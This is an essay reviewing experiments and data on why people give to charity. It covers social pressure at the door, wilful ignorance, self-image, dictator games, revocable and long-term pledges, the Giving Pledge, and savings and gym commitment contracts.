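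Someone who cares only about how many people survive has no reason to mind whether the good result comes with an outbreak in the north or the south, even though the mobile clinic would save more people in the north. If the southern clinic could save only 20 people, the two options would offer her the same chances of the same totals. It could save two more than that, so she should choose it, even if she badly wanted to avoid a low total. Greaves and colleagues conclude that aversion to risk in one's own contribution cannot be pure benevolence. They don't object to every preference about the difference one makes. If Ana maximised the number of people she could expect to save, she would also choose the southern clinic, with an expected 11 people saved rather than ten.

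The same aversion can make a group of donors do worse by everyone's standards. In another of their examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two people but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves four people or nobody. Exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed. If both choose the safe project, they save four people but do the harm twice, when taking the risk together would have saved four people without any harm.

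Some donors in Null's experiment seemed to split their gifts out of caution. An investor who spreads her savings protects most of what she owns, but a donor's $100 is a tiny share of what the world spends on fighting poverty. Splitting it hardly changes the uncertainty about how much good all that spending does, but it does make her less likely to have achieved nothing herself. If each of two charities has an even chance of doing no good, independently of the other, splitting cuts that risk from 50% to 25%. These donors' caution therefore suggests that they cared about their own contribution.

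Greaves and colleagues think such preferences are common, but their evidence is anecdotal. In the last row of the table from Caviola and colleagues, people favoured the charity that was sure to save lives, but many of them wrongly believed that it did more good. After the explanation, people were still less willing to give to the riskier charity than to call it more effective. Aversion to risk in their own contributions could explain this difference. However, *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving* reports little evidence that people's attitudes to risk predict which kind of charity they choose.

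Someone might defend these preferences by saying that she wants her life to mean something, and that a clinic nobody used would not give it meaning. Greaves and colleagues find this barely coherent if the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence, because she would be serving benevolence badly. That objection does not apply to a donor who openly wants some achievements of her own, but she then has an act-centred preference, whatever else she cares about.

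### Partial concern, loyalty and attention

Donors who ignore effectiveness may still care about results, because "the most good for the most people" is only one way to rank them. A woman who chooses job training in her town over meals for children abroad may care more about her neighbours. Chan and Feldman again found that people favour their own group, by about half a standard deviation. Favouring her neighbours can be a preference about the world, provided she would be just as pleased if somebody else paid for the training. Greaves and colleagues allow that benevolence may give extra weight to the people closest to us. But a donor who favours one group should still care how much good a gift does within that group. Berman and colleagues found some sign of this, as participants chose the most effective charity more often when the charities served similar causes.

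Partial concern cannot explain everything Berman and colleagues found. In one study, they randomly assigned participants to imagine giving money to one of three departments at a medical centre, either as a donor or as the centre's president. When participants saw no ratings, the role made no detectable difference to their choice. When they saw ratings showing that arthritis research would help patients most and cancer research least, the presidents followed the ratings more than the donors did. Because the roles were assigned at random, the two groups presumably cared about cancer patients equally. The donors seem to have felt freer to follow their own preferences because the money was theirs.

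Loyalty to a cause can be a preference about the world or an act-centred one. A man whose mother died of cancer may want fewer people to die of it, or he may want to keep supporting the cancer charity that helped her. His response to news that another organisation could save more cancer patients with his money would show which he wants. Null's three charities had much the same mission, so loyalty to the fight against poverty gave donors no reason to turn down a better match, though loyalty to CARE or Oxfam might have given them one.

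Limited attention can hide a donor's preferences, but it isn't itself a preference. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) found that people who saw a single charity responded to its overheads and neglected how many lives it saved per dollar, because overheads are easier to judge. Most donors encounter charities this way, one appeal at a time. If Ana has never compared her charity with another, her loyalty is weak evidence about whether she would accept more deaths from malaria to stay with it. It would be much stronger evidence if she had seen the comparison, believed it and stayed anyway.

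## How much giving is done to look good, to others or to oneself?

People often give because someone has asked them to, sometimes in person. A woman who hands $5 to a collector on her doorstep may care about the charity, or she may just hate saying no to a stranger's face. An observer can tell which by watching what she does when she knows the collector is coming, because she has a reason to be out if she only dislikes refusing, but not if she wants to give.

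### Avoiding the request

For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent collectors to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago to ask for money for either a well-regarded local children's hospital or an unfamiliar hurricane research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

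About 41% of the households without a warning opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this by 9%, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23%. The plain flyer made almost no difference to how many households gave. The box reduced the share who gave to the hospital by 28%, from about 7%, and to the research centre by 40%, from about 5%. Nearly all of this drop was in gifts of $10 or less. Households could also post a cheque or give online without meeting a collector, but only one did.

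The hospital result is weaker than it looks. In the raw figures, slightly more households gave to the hospital when they had the box, and the fall appears only after adjusting for differences between dates and collectors. The fall is statistically significant for the two charities together but not for the hospital alone.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that refusing a collector for the hospital felt about as bad as losing $3.80, and that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. Those donors may still have cared about sick children. Suppose the $3.80 of discomfort shrinks steadily to zero as the gift rises to $10, so that each dollar given removes 38 cents of it. A woman who puts no value on the hospital's work will still refuse, because giving a dollar would spare her only 38 cents of discomfort. Another woman values each dollar the hospital gets at 70 cents. She would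 never post a cheque, but at the door each dollar she gives is worth $1.08 to her, including the 38 cents of relief, so she gives $10. This leaves her $3 worse off than if she had been out, but refusing would have left her $3.80 worse off. She will tick the box to opt out of the visit if she gets the chance, although she does care about the children a little.

DellaVigna and colleagues also warn that people may have other motives when they don't give at the door. In a survey of the same area, excluding answers above $1,000, people reported giving an average of $26 a year at the door, $115 by post and $295 in other ways, such as through employers and friends. Nobody comes to Ana's door to collect her $500 each month, so she can't be continuing to pay for fear of refusing a collector, though that fear could have led her to sign up.

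In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) studied shoppers at a supermarket near Boston in the weeks before Christmas. Collectors for the Salvation Army, a Christian charity, rang bells at one or both of the main doors. In some sessions they neither spoke nor looked at anyone except to thank donors. In others they tried to make eye contact with each shopper and said "Please give today."

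When a collector stood at one door, speaking to shoppers instead of staying silent raised the number of donors by 55% and the money collected by 69%. But nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went another way when the collector spoke. Almost nobody avoided the silent collectors.

A completely selfish shopper would gain nothing from a detour, since she could walk past the collector and keep her money. Andreoni and colleagues think that the people who avoided the door knew a direct request would arouse their sympathy, and that they would then give more than they had planned or feel guilty. They compare this to staying away from chocolate cake. They argue that concern for one's image cannot explain why asking increases giving, because a shopper can look just as generous by giving to a collector who only rings a bell. But she may look worse if she refuses a collector who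 speaks, because it is harder to act as if she hadn't noticed once someone has looked at her and asked. Andreoni and colleagues grant that the social pressure model from the Chicago study could also explain their results.

They had overlooked a third door, so they had to estimate how many people used it from the drop in traffic at the other two. Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues (2015), in *Fair weather avoidance*, repeated the experiment at a store in Alaska with only two doors, where a collector sold $1 pins for a kidney charity. His presence reduced traffic through his door by 8.9% in normal weather and had no detectable effect on a day when it was 0°F. He worked only an hour that day, but the result suggests that the discomfort of being asked is modest, since most people would put up with it to avoid a longer walk in the cold.

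### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid finding out that someone needs their help. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between two options, A and B, each of which paid both the participant and another person. The payments depended on which of two games they were playing.

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the other person | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the other person |
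| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the other person | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the other person |

When participants knew that their interests conflicted with the other person's, 74% gave up $1 so that the other person would get $4 more. Another group saw only their own payments, but could click a button to find out for free whether their interests conflicted. According to Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, 44% never clicked. When interests did conflict, only 37% of this group gave up the $1. So about half of the people who would have made the sacrifice had they known about the conflict did not make it when they could avoid finding out.

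Anyone who would choose B for the other person's sake has a reason to click. Suppose a participant values each dollar the other person gets at 50 cents. If she doesn't click, A is her better option, worth $6 plus half of the other person's expected $3, or $7.50. If she clicks, she can choose B when their interests conflict, for a value of $7.50, and A when they agree, for a value of $8.50. The average is $8, so the free information is worth 50 cents to her.

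Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether participants stayed ignorant just to avoid the effort of clicking. Participants had to open one of two folders, so learning the other person's payment took no more effort than remaining ignorant. The procedure also prevented the experimenters from knowing who had chosen what. When participants knew that interests conflicted, 78% chose B, compared with 22% when they could avoid knowing. The study had only 54 students, and half of them made no choices that affected anyone's pay.

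Larger collections of studies confirm that people avoid such information, but the effect on generosity is smaller than in the original experiment. Across 14 studies combined by Grossman and Hua, 45% of participants (1,492 of 3,332) stayed ignorant, with rates from 16% to 73% in individual studies. Some researchers found no effect, including in Norwegian samples and with donations to charity. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) analysed 33,603 decisions and found that the chance to stay ignorant reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the original drop.

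### When taking is allowed

In the usual dictator game, the least generous choice is to give nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) let some participants take money from the other person. Both people started with $5, and the one deciding had another $5 to share. In the last version, both had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

| What the participant could do | Participants | Share who gave something | Average result |
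|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | Gave $1.33 |
| Give up to $5, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | Gave $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | Took $2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | Took $1.00 |

Suppose a participant in the first version gives $1. She ends up with $9 and the other person with $6, and she has shown that she prefers this to having $10 while the other person has $5. If she cares how the money ends up, she should like $11 for herself and $4 for the other person even less. The chance to take a dollar should therefore make no difference to her, yet when List added it, the share who gave fell by half. Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar change when he let people give as many as seven units of money or take as many as two.

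In *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* (2008), Bardsley considers two interpretations and thinks his data favour the one in which the game measures how people respond to cues. On this interpretation, a student who is handed money and asked whether she would like to share it assumes she is expected to give, because she can only give or not give. When she can also take money from the other player, she no longer assumes this.

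The other interpretation is that people really do care about others, but their concern depends on the available options. Like Sen's dinner guest, who would take an apple but not the last one, a participant may think giving nothing is mean when it is the least generous option, but decent when she could have taken $5. List's last version gives this view some support. Two-thirds of the participants neither gave nor took, so they passed up as much as $5 they could have taken from a stranger. A defender of the first interpretation could reply that earning the money is itself a cue to leave other people's pay alone.

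On either interpretation, the gifts don't reveal a stable preference about the world. If the participant is following cues, she may have no view about how much the stranger should get. If she is avoiding meanness, she has a consistent rule, but it concerns her own conduct, and whether the final amounts satisfy it depends on what else she could have done. List also mentions that people may give in the ordinary game to avoid appearing completely selfish, even to themselves.

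### Being one's own audience

The participants in Larson and Capra's experiment were anonymous even to the experimenters, but each knew what she had done. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec (2003) proposed that people value a choice partly for its results and partly for what they learn from it about their own character. Someone who acts in order to learn something good about her own character is self-signalling.

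Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who developed a related theory in 2006, use imperfect memory to explain how a person could learn about her motives from her own behaviour, even though she was there when she made the choice. Ana may remember for years that she made her pledge but soon forget how she felt at the time, and she will then judge her character partly by what she did. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* describes this as a person with two selves, separated in time, where the later self remembers the earlier one imperfectly. The later self still knows about an anonymous gift, so even anonymous giving may be done to look good to oneself.

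An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the results with the button. Suppose a participant doesn't care what the other person gets, but would like to think of herself as caring. She will later estimate the probability that she is a caring person. Certainty would be worth $2 to her, and lower probabilities proportionally less, so one half would be worth $1. Her estimate starts at one half. She believes that when interests are known to conflict, 90% of caring people and 10% of uncaring people choose B.

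If she knows that interests conflict, B gives her $5 and raises the probability to 0.9, which is worth $1.80, for a total of $6.80. A gives her $6 but lowers the probability to 0.1, which is worth $0.20, for a total of $6.20. She therefore chooses B, and the other person gets $5 even though she is indifferent to him.

Now suppose she can avoid knowing, and thinks that caring people are as likely as anyone else to skip the button. She learns nothing about herself by skipping it, so the probability stays at one half and A is worth $7. If she clicks and interests agree, she chooses A, as everyone would, and gets the same $7. If she clicks and they conflict, the best she can do is $6.80. She therefore doesn't click. *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) develops a full model of this kind, in which ignorance lets a person keep believing that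 she would have acted well if she had known.

Her excuse works only if she can believe that a caring person might also have skipped the button. This may be why the default matters. Grossman and Hua describe an earlier experiment by Grossman in which participants most often stayed ignorant when that was the default, less often when they had to choose either way, and least often when they had to opt out of seeing the information. People who go out of their way to stay ignorant will find it harder to blame haste. But inattention could produce much the same pattern, since people who aren't paying attention stick with the default.

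In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) tested this more directly with 6,421 participants. They kept the game almost the same but changed it so that ignorance could not protect a person's image. Image mattered, but much less than earlier researchers had supposed. In an earlier draft with 4,626 participants, they reported that 66% to 81% of the information avoidance remained when image could not be the reason. Some people were confused, lazy or inattentive, while others wanted to avoid bad news or a choice between their own interests and someone else's.

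If those percentages applied to the 45% of participants who stay ignorant across studies, image concerns would account for roughly 9 to 15 of the 45 percentage points. That would be enough to produce the evidence Vu and colleagues found, which is consistent with people seeking excuses to protect their self-image. But a participant who doesn't click because she is lazy or inattentive hasn't shown much concern for the other person either, since she only had to click a button.

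Suppose Ana never reads her charity's reports on whether people use the nets. She might be protecting a flattering view of herself, but she might also be busy or trust the staff. If she read reports about the charity's successes but skipped those about its failures, that would be stronger evidence that she was protecting her self-image.

### Help with little audience

People sometimes give something up to help strangers when few people are watching. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) had research assistants hand in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at places such as banks, hotels and museums in 40 countries. The assistants said they had found the wallet on the street, then left. Each wallet was a transparent case holding business cards with the owner's e-mail address, and the researchers recorded whether the employee who took it e-mailed the owner.

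About 40% of the employees wrote to the owner when the wallet contained no money, and 51% did when it contained the equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where Cohn and colleagues also tried a larger sum of about $94, 46% wrote when there was no money, 61% when there was the smaller sum, and 72% when there was the larger one. A selfish employee would have been less likely to write when the wallet contained more money.

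The researchers also varied whether the wallet contained a key, which is valuable to the owner but useless to anyone else. Employees were about nine percentage points more likely to write to the owner when there was a key, which suggests that some of them cared about the owner's loss. But this concern doesn't explain the whole effect of the money, because people in a separate survey said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it had more money in it. Employees may therefore have returned the money partly to avoid thinking of themselves as thieves. Colleagues may also have seen the wallet arrive, so some employees may have wanted to look honest to them.

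In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* (2023), Yang and colleagues repeated the lost-wallet experiment in China and found that many employees who didn't e-mail the owner had kept the wallet safe. Counting e-mails alone would have made them look less honest than they were.

Giving a kidney to a stranger is a far greater sacrifice than writing an e-mail. According to estimates in *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of vegetarian children that also discusses unusual altruism, more than 1,000 people in Britain and about 4,000 in the United States donated a kidney to a stranger between 2001 and 2022. In *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists*, Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) compared such donors and five other groups, including heroic rescuers, bone marrow donors and aid workers, with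 ordinary people. The altruists scored higher on a personality trait called honesty-humility. They also differed in social discounting, which is the tendency to value a benefit less when it goes to someone more distant from oneself. Most people would give up more money for a close friend than for a stranger, but the gap was smaller for the altruists.

*Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 kidney donors with 58 similar people who had not donated. The donors were more concerned about harm and more inclined to think people should help everyone impartially. The two groups did not differ detectably in their basic values, such as how much they cared about achievement or tradition.

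These findings fit a real concern for strangers, but they don't rule out a desire to look good to others or to oneself. Relatives and hospital staff know about a kidney donor's sacrifice, and someone who donated to feel like a caring person would probably also describe herself as one in a questionnaire. The size of the sacrifice doesn't rule out that desire either, because a theorist can always suppose that she values her self-image enough to undergo surgery for it.

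A gift is evidence that a person cares about others only if caring people are more likely to give than uncaring people. If everyone gave only for self-image, a gift would not be evidence of concern for others, and nobody could use it to persuade herself that she cared. So self-signalling can explain why some people imitate those who care, but only if others really do care, or are at least widely believed to.

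A thorough imitator is also hard to detect. If Ana will think well of herself only when she does whatever a caring person would do, she will read the bad reports, switch to a better charity and keep paying in secret. Her behaviour differs from a caring person's only where she can deceive herself, which is why the button is a better test than the size of a gift. In the original experiment, the 37% who gave up a dollar by choosing B when interests conflicted had all pressed the button first, at the risk of finding a reason to do so.

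## What do pledges and long-term plans show about lasting wishes?

A pledge lets a donor decide now and pay later. In *Time inconsistent charitable giving*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) tested whether this delay makes people more willing to give. They asked participants at a university laboratory in San Diego to donate $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households in Africa. The participants came twice, a week apart, and decided on the first visit. 31% agreed to give when the $5 would come out of that day's pay, compared with 45% when it would come out of the following week's pay.

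Delaying a gift should make no difference if people feel both its satisfaction and its cost when they pay. The delay would postpone both, so a gift not worth making today would not be worth making next week either. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia propose that part of the benefit comes earlier, when a person says yes and so looks generous to the experimenter or to herself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant would get $4 worth of satisfaction from the charity receiving her $5. Saying yes also improves her image that day, which is worth 80 cents to her. If she has to pay that day, she gets $4.80 worth of benefit for $5, so she refuses. If she pays next week, the gift comes up again at the second visit, and looking generous then is worth another 40 cents. That raises the benefit to $5.20, so she agrees. If she also values next week's money less than today's, she has even more reason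 to agree.

Without any change in her wishes, a donor can happily say yes today to a gift next week, knowing that she would refuse if someone asked her next week for $5 on the spot. So her early yes is poor evidence that she will want to give when the time comes.

### Who wants to be bound

The two groups in that experiment were different people, so it didn't show anyone changing their mind. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia therefore asked 163 other participants twice about the same $5 gift, first a week before it was due and again on the day. About 25% agreed both times and 38% refused both times. The remaining 36.8% changed their answer, 37 people from yes to no and 23 from no to yes.

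Only one of the two answers would count. In the first week, each participant chose a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that it would be the early one. Choosing 90% nearly committed a participant to her early answer, while choosing 10% left her mostly free to change it. The table shows what happened to the 78 people who agreed early.

| Chance that the early answer would count | Agreed early | Agreed again on the day |
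|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| 50% | 21 | 15 (71%) |
| 90% | 21 | 14 (67%) |

Of the 37 who agreed early and then refused, 24 had chosen 10%. Their early yes cost them 50 cents on average.

Economists often treat a person's wish to restrict their own future choices as a sign of inconsistent preferences. For example, if Joe wants to choose fruit at the cafeteria but expects to take cake, he has a reason to ask the staff to hide the cake. He wouldn't need to ask if he always chose fruit.

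Concern for image reverses this. A person who expects to refuse when the time comes wants credit for agreeing early without having to give, so she avoids being bound. Someone who expects to give loses nothing by binding herself, and it makes her look more generous. On this account, a donor's willingness to be bound is evidence that she will still want to give later.

The results only partly fit the model. As it predicts, people who kept their options open were much less likely to agree again, but those who chose even odds were as reliable as those who chose 90%. The model also implies that everyone who means to agree both times will choose 90%, but only 14 of the 41 people who did agree both times had chosen it. It also doesn't explain why, if people were trying to impress others, 23 of them refused early and agreed later. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia grant that some participants may have misunderstood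 the choice of odds. They also note that some of the same patterns could arise if people mildly like flexibility and fail to foresee their reluctance to pay.

A third experiment gave more direct evidence because the researchers announced some of each person's choices to the 20 or so other participants in the session. Announcing the early answer and the chosen odds raised early agreement by 15 percentage points. When the researchers announced the later answer as well, early agreement rose by 11 points, but agreement on the day did not rise, although the model had predicted it would. When they announced only the early answer, agreement on the day fell by about 14 points. People evidently care who will hear their answers, and some care less about giving once nobody else will hear.

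The terms of Ana's pledge are therefore some evidence of her intentions. If she looked for a pledge that would be hard to leave, she probably expected to go on wanting to pay. Her intentions are less clear if she announced the pledge to her friends but made sure she could cancel quietly.

### Pledges that people can take back

Charities accept many pledges that they can't enforce. In *The Pledging Puzzle*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) studied such pledges by letting people agree to give $5 and then asking them a week later to confirm. Some participants could only pledge or refuse, while others could also give immediately. The researchers e-mailed a thank-you note to some pledgers, chosen at random, within hours of the pledge.

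| What participants could do in the first week | Gave at once | Pledged | Backed out without a thank-you note | Backed out after a thank-you note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give or refuse | 31% | – | – | – |
| Pledge or refuse | – | 65% | 47% (15 of 32) | 43% (17 of 40) |
| Give, pledge or refuse | 21% | 48% | 71% (17 of 24) | 48% (34 of 71) |

The 71% who backed out of their pledges had all turned down a chance to give immediately. The keenest donors had taken that chance, so the pledgers were mostly people who were unsure about giving or who disliked refusing. If the immediate donors are counted as keeping their word, the share who backed out falls to 49%, almost the same as among those who could only pledge. The chance to give immediately changed who was left to pledge but did not make people less reliable.

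Without a thank-you note, pledges raised little extra money. About 35% of participants in each of the two groups that could pledge ended up giving, compared with 31% of those who had to give at once or refuse. Most of the additional people who said yes in the first week ended up not giving.

Thanking people made a large difference where they could also have given at once, but the comparison rests on only 24 pledgers who received no note, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). In that group, those who received a note reported feeling more pressure to donate and more regret about their decisions. The note did not make people like the charity more. A pledge kept after a thank-you note is therefore weaker evidence that the donor cares about the people the charity helps, because she may have found it harder to refuse.

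The 71% figure is also a poor guide to how often people break serious promises. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia deliberately avoided the word "pledge", and participants who said yes also said, "Ask me again next week, and I will make my final decision." Someone who then backed out had hardly broken her word. Ana promised her charity ten years of payments without that condition, and she would probably also feel some obligation to pay because she had promised and the charity was relying on her.

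### A tenth of one's income

Members of Giving What We Can make a much more demanding pledge, and its records show how many of them go on reporting gifts. In *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025), 59% of people who had taken the 10% Pledge recorded a donation in their first year, and about 30% did so five years later. Whitfield fitted a curve to the share who record anything *t* years after the first:

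P(t) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

By this formula, the share is 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five. It falls by about a quarter in the first of those years but by only about 2% between the fifth and the sixth.

This slowing could occur even if no individual member grew more determined. Suppose that of every 59 people who record a gift in their first year, 28 will continue indefinitely, while each of the other 31 has about an even chance of stopping in any year. Fewer people would drop out each year because fewer of those likely to stop would remain. The curve fits this explanation, but it also fits one in which giving gradually becomes a habit. It also covers only ten years, less than a third of the 35 years that Whitfield expects a typical pledge to last.

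Whitfield found that members who still recorded gifts gave a fairly steady average of about $8,500 a year. According to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, members drop out faster than Whitfield had estimated, but those who stay give more over time. People who begin with a trial pledge and then take the 10% Pledge stay at much higher rates than other members. They know what regular giving costs them before they take the 10% Pledge, and those who disliked it have had a chance to leave. Their pledges are probably better evidence of a lasting wish than pledges made without a trial.

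The pledge does not require members to record their gifts, so some who record nothing may still be giving. Whitfield's team surveyed members who had recorded nothing in 2023, and only about 10% replied. Of the 48 who replied, 28 said they had given to highly effective charities that year. The team then contacted 50 people who had not replied. Six said they had given nothing to such charities, and two others said they had donated but gave no usable figure.

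The estimate depends heavily on these few answers. About 65% of the members who had pledged before 2023 recorded no gift that year. If all of them resembled the 48, roughly 73% of members gave something to highly effective charities in 2023. If those who ignored the first survey resembled the six, only about 40% did. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because people who have kept a pledge have less reason to ignore a survey about it. But that figure includes members who gave less than a tenth of their income and leaves out those who gave only to other charities.

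Some records instead overstate giving. Members can enter a recurring donation that they make elsewhere, and until recently the website kept counting it unless they ended the entry. Someone could therefore stop giving, forget to update the website, and appear to have kept donating for years.

Giving What We Can registered 1,450 new 10% Pledges in 2023 and 2024, while only 103 existing ones formally ended. Very few people announce that they are leaving, so counting only formal endings would make it seem that members almost never leave.

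Most respondents to the follow-up survey said they either meant to give in future or had lacked the income to give in 2023. They may have been sincere or embarrassed. A year without a gift could mean that a member has stopped caring, is short of money, or has put off giving, as Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's pledgers put off saying no.

### People who drifted away

Tracing people individually is one way to avoid missing those who leave without saying so. For *Empirical data on value drift* (Savoie, 2018), Joey Savoie looked back at 38 people he had met during his first year in the effective altruism movement. All had been involved for at least six months and had done something substantial, such as taking a pledge or running a group. Sixteen had devoted roughly half their money or effort to the movement's aims, and nine of them still did so about five years later. Of the 22 who had devoted roughly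 a tenth, eight still did.

More than half of these people had cut back, though many had been very confident that they would not. Savoie thinks the true rate may be higher, because he tends to make friends with more dedicated people and lose touch with those who leave. A smaller share of the more dedicated group cut back, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. His percentages are also his own rough judgements of how important the movement was in someone's life.

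It is even less certain that those who cut back had changed their values. Savoie found that many had started work, moved to another city, married or had children. In the comments on his essay, one reader objected that a person may care as much as before but find it harder to act. She had recently had a baby, and people who had known her for years assumed that she no longer cared about having a high impact. Nobody assumed this about the baby's father. These people were inferring her values from her behaviour, or from how they expected her to behave, and by her account they were wrong.

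Savoie replied that he had meant "value drift" to cover both kinds of change. That broad definition is reasonable for predicting how much help people will give, but it doesn't help us find out whether their wishes lasted. Whether a real change of values would release someone from a pledge is a separate question.

Savoie advises people to plan for the possibility that their motivation will fade. They can put money for charity into a fund they can't withdraw it from, or ask an employer to send part of their pay to charity before they see it. This is good advice for people who want charities to get the money, but it makes their later giving weaker evidence of what they want by then.

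### Half a fortune

Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett founded the Giving Pledge in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. By July 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, according to *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a report by the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that is critical of the pledge. The Institute estimates that of the 22 American signers who had died, eight gave away at least half of their wealth and 13 gave less, which leaves one unaccounted for. Some of the estates are still unsettled.

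Among the living Americans who signed the pledge in 2010, only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half of their wealth. They had given an estimated $4.76 billion, or 62%, and had $2.93 billion left. Signers can also meet the pledge through their wills, so none of the others had broken it, and it is almost impossible for a living signer to do so.

The Institute's measure of progress also mixes a signer's generosity with her investment returns, because it divides her gifts by the sum of her gifts and her remaining wealth. If she starts with $10 billion and gives away $6 billion, she has given 60%. If the other $4 billion then grows to $12 billion, the figure falls to 33%, although she has taken nothing back. By 2025, the combined wealth of the 2010 signers who are still billionaires had grown by almost three times its original amount, before adjusting for inflation.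 They could have kept pace by giving more, and most did not, but falling behind in this way is different from changing one's mind.

Even a signer who keeps the pledge may give up very little. In *My Philanthropic Pledge* (Buffett, 2010), Buffett promised more than 99% of his wealth and wrote that his family would "give up nothing we need or want". He contrasted his family with people who go without films and dinners out to give. If sacrifice is the measure of concern, as Yudkowsky suggests, Ana's $500 a month may show more concern than a gift of several billion dollars.

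About 80% of what the original signers have given went to private foundations, so a signer can keep the pledge while she or her family retains a say in how the money is used. She may want that control because she thinks she can do more good with the money or because she wants to be the one who does the good, and the total she has given cannot show which.

In 2026, Buffett ended his support for the Gates Foundation as he distanced himself from Gates. He had given the foundation $48 billion by then. *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation* (Lake, 2026) describes his commitment to it as a lifetime one. *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he directed his fortune to charitable organisations run by his family instead. Someone who followed only his gifts to the Gates Foundation would have concluded that his commitment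 had ended, even though his giving continued with different recipients. He still had about $158 billion when he died at the start of December 2026, so whether he kept the 99% pledge depends mostly on what happens to his estate.

Other signers have reconsidered. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, disappeared from the list in 2024. Shibu (2026) reports in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows* that in 2025 Larry Ellison, a founder of the software company Oracle, said he was "amending" his pledge so that he could fund his own research institute. The investor Peter Thiel said that most of the signers he had spoken to regretted signing. But he had been urging about a dozen of them to withdraw, so some may have told him what he wanted to hear.

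The Giving Pledge also attracts few new signatures now. CNN counted 96 in the pledge's first two years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Why did Giving Pledge billionaires abandon Warren Buffett's plan?* (2026), but with less than a month of 2026 left, its website listed only four for that year. The economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the decline, writing in *Good Riddance to the 'Giving Pledge'* (2026) that the pledge was always a vote for "affectation and image over substance".

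Fewer billionaires have signed the pledge since it became unfashionable. We would expect this if billionaires had signed mainly to look good, but also if the most willing had joined early or the rest had lost faith in charities. Armstrong said in 2026 that much philanthropy makes the world worse. If he believes that, he may have withdrawn while caring just as much about how the world goes.

People can make large gifts without signing a pledge. The investor George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge, yet he has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune (Lake, 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). His wish to give may have been as lasting as any signer's, and an observer who looked only at pledges would have missed it.

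### Plans that nobody else cares about

Other people usually know about a pledge to charity, and the recipient often relies on it. This is less true of plans to save money or exercise more, so those plans might show more clearly what people lastingly want for themselves. Economists have studied such plans by offering people a chance to restrict their own later choices.

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006), reports an experiment with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 customers an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so the restriction was its only attraction, and 28% of the customers opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among all the customers offered the account, including those who declined it, than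 in a comparison group.

These customers seem to have wanted to save but not trusted themselves to do it. If so, they were protecting a lasting wish from their own temporary ones. But a customer might also lock up her money to keep it from a husband who spends it or relatives who ask for it. In that case, her own wishes might never have wavered.

Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) raised a more worrying possibility in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, a study of 1,248 gym members. They let members choose between a guaranteed sum of money and the same sum paid only if they visited the gym at least a set number of times. Members could only lose money by choosing the second option, so those who chose it seemed to want a penalty for staying at home. Many members chose it, and it increased attendance.

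Carrera and colleagues also offered gym members the opposite contract, which paid only if they visited fewer than a set number of times. About half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often. Hardly anyone should have taken both if people choose such contracts because they want to exercise more.

Few people can have had a lasting wish to do both. Some probably misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may have thought that a contract offered by researchers must be good for them. Choosing a contract also had little to do with how inconsistent members were, or thought they were. Some people who accept a restriction surely want to protect a plan from temptation, but an observer can't identify them from the contract to go more often alone.

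The customers in the Philippines could not choose an account that would make saving harder, so nobody knows how many would have accepted one. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia acknowledge the same doubt about the donors who chose how firmly to commit to an early decision to give. Similarly, no charity will ask Ana to pledge to give less.

### When inertia looks like resolve

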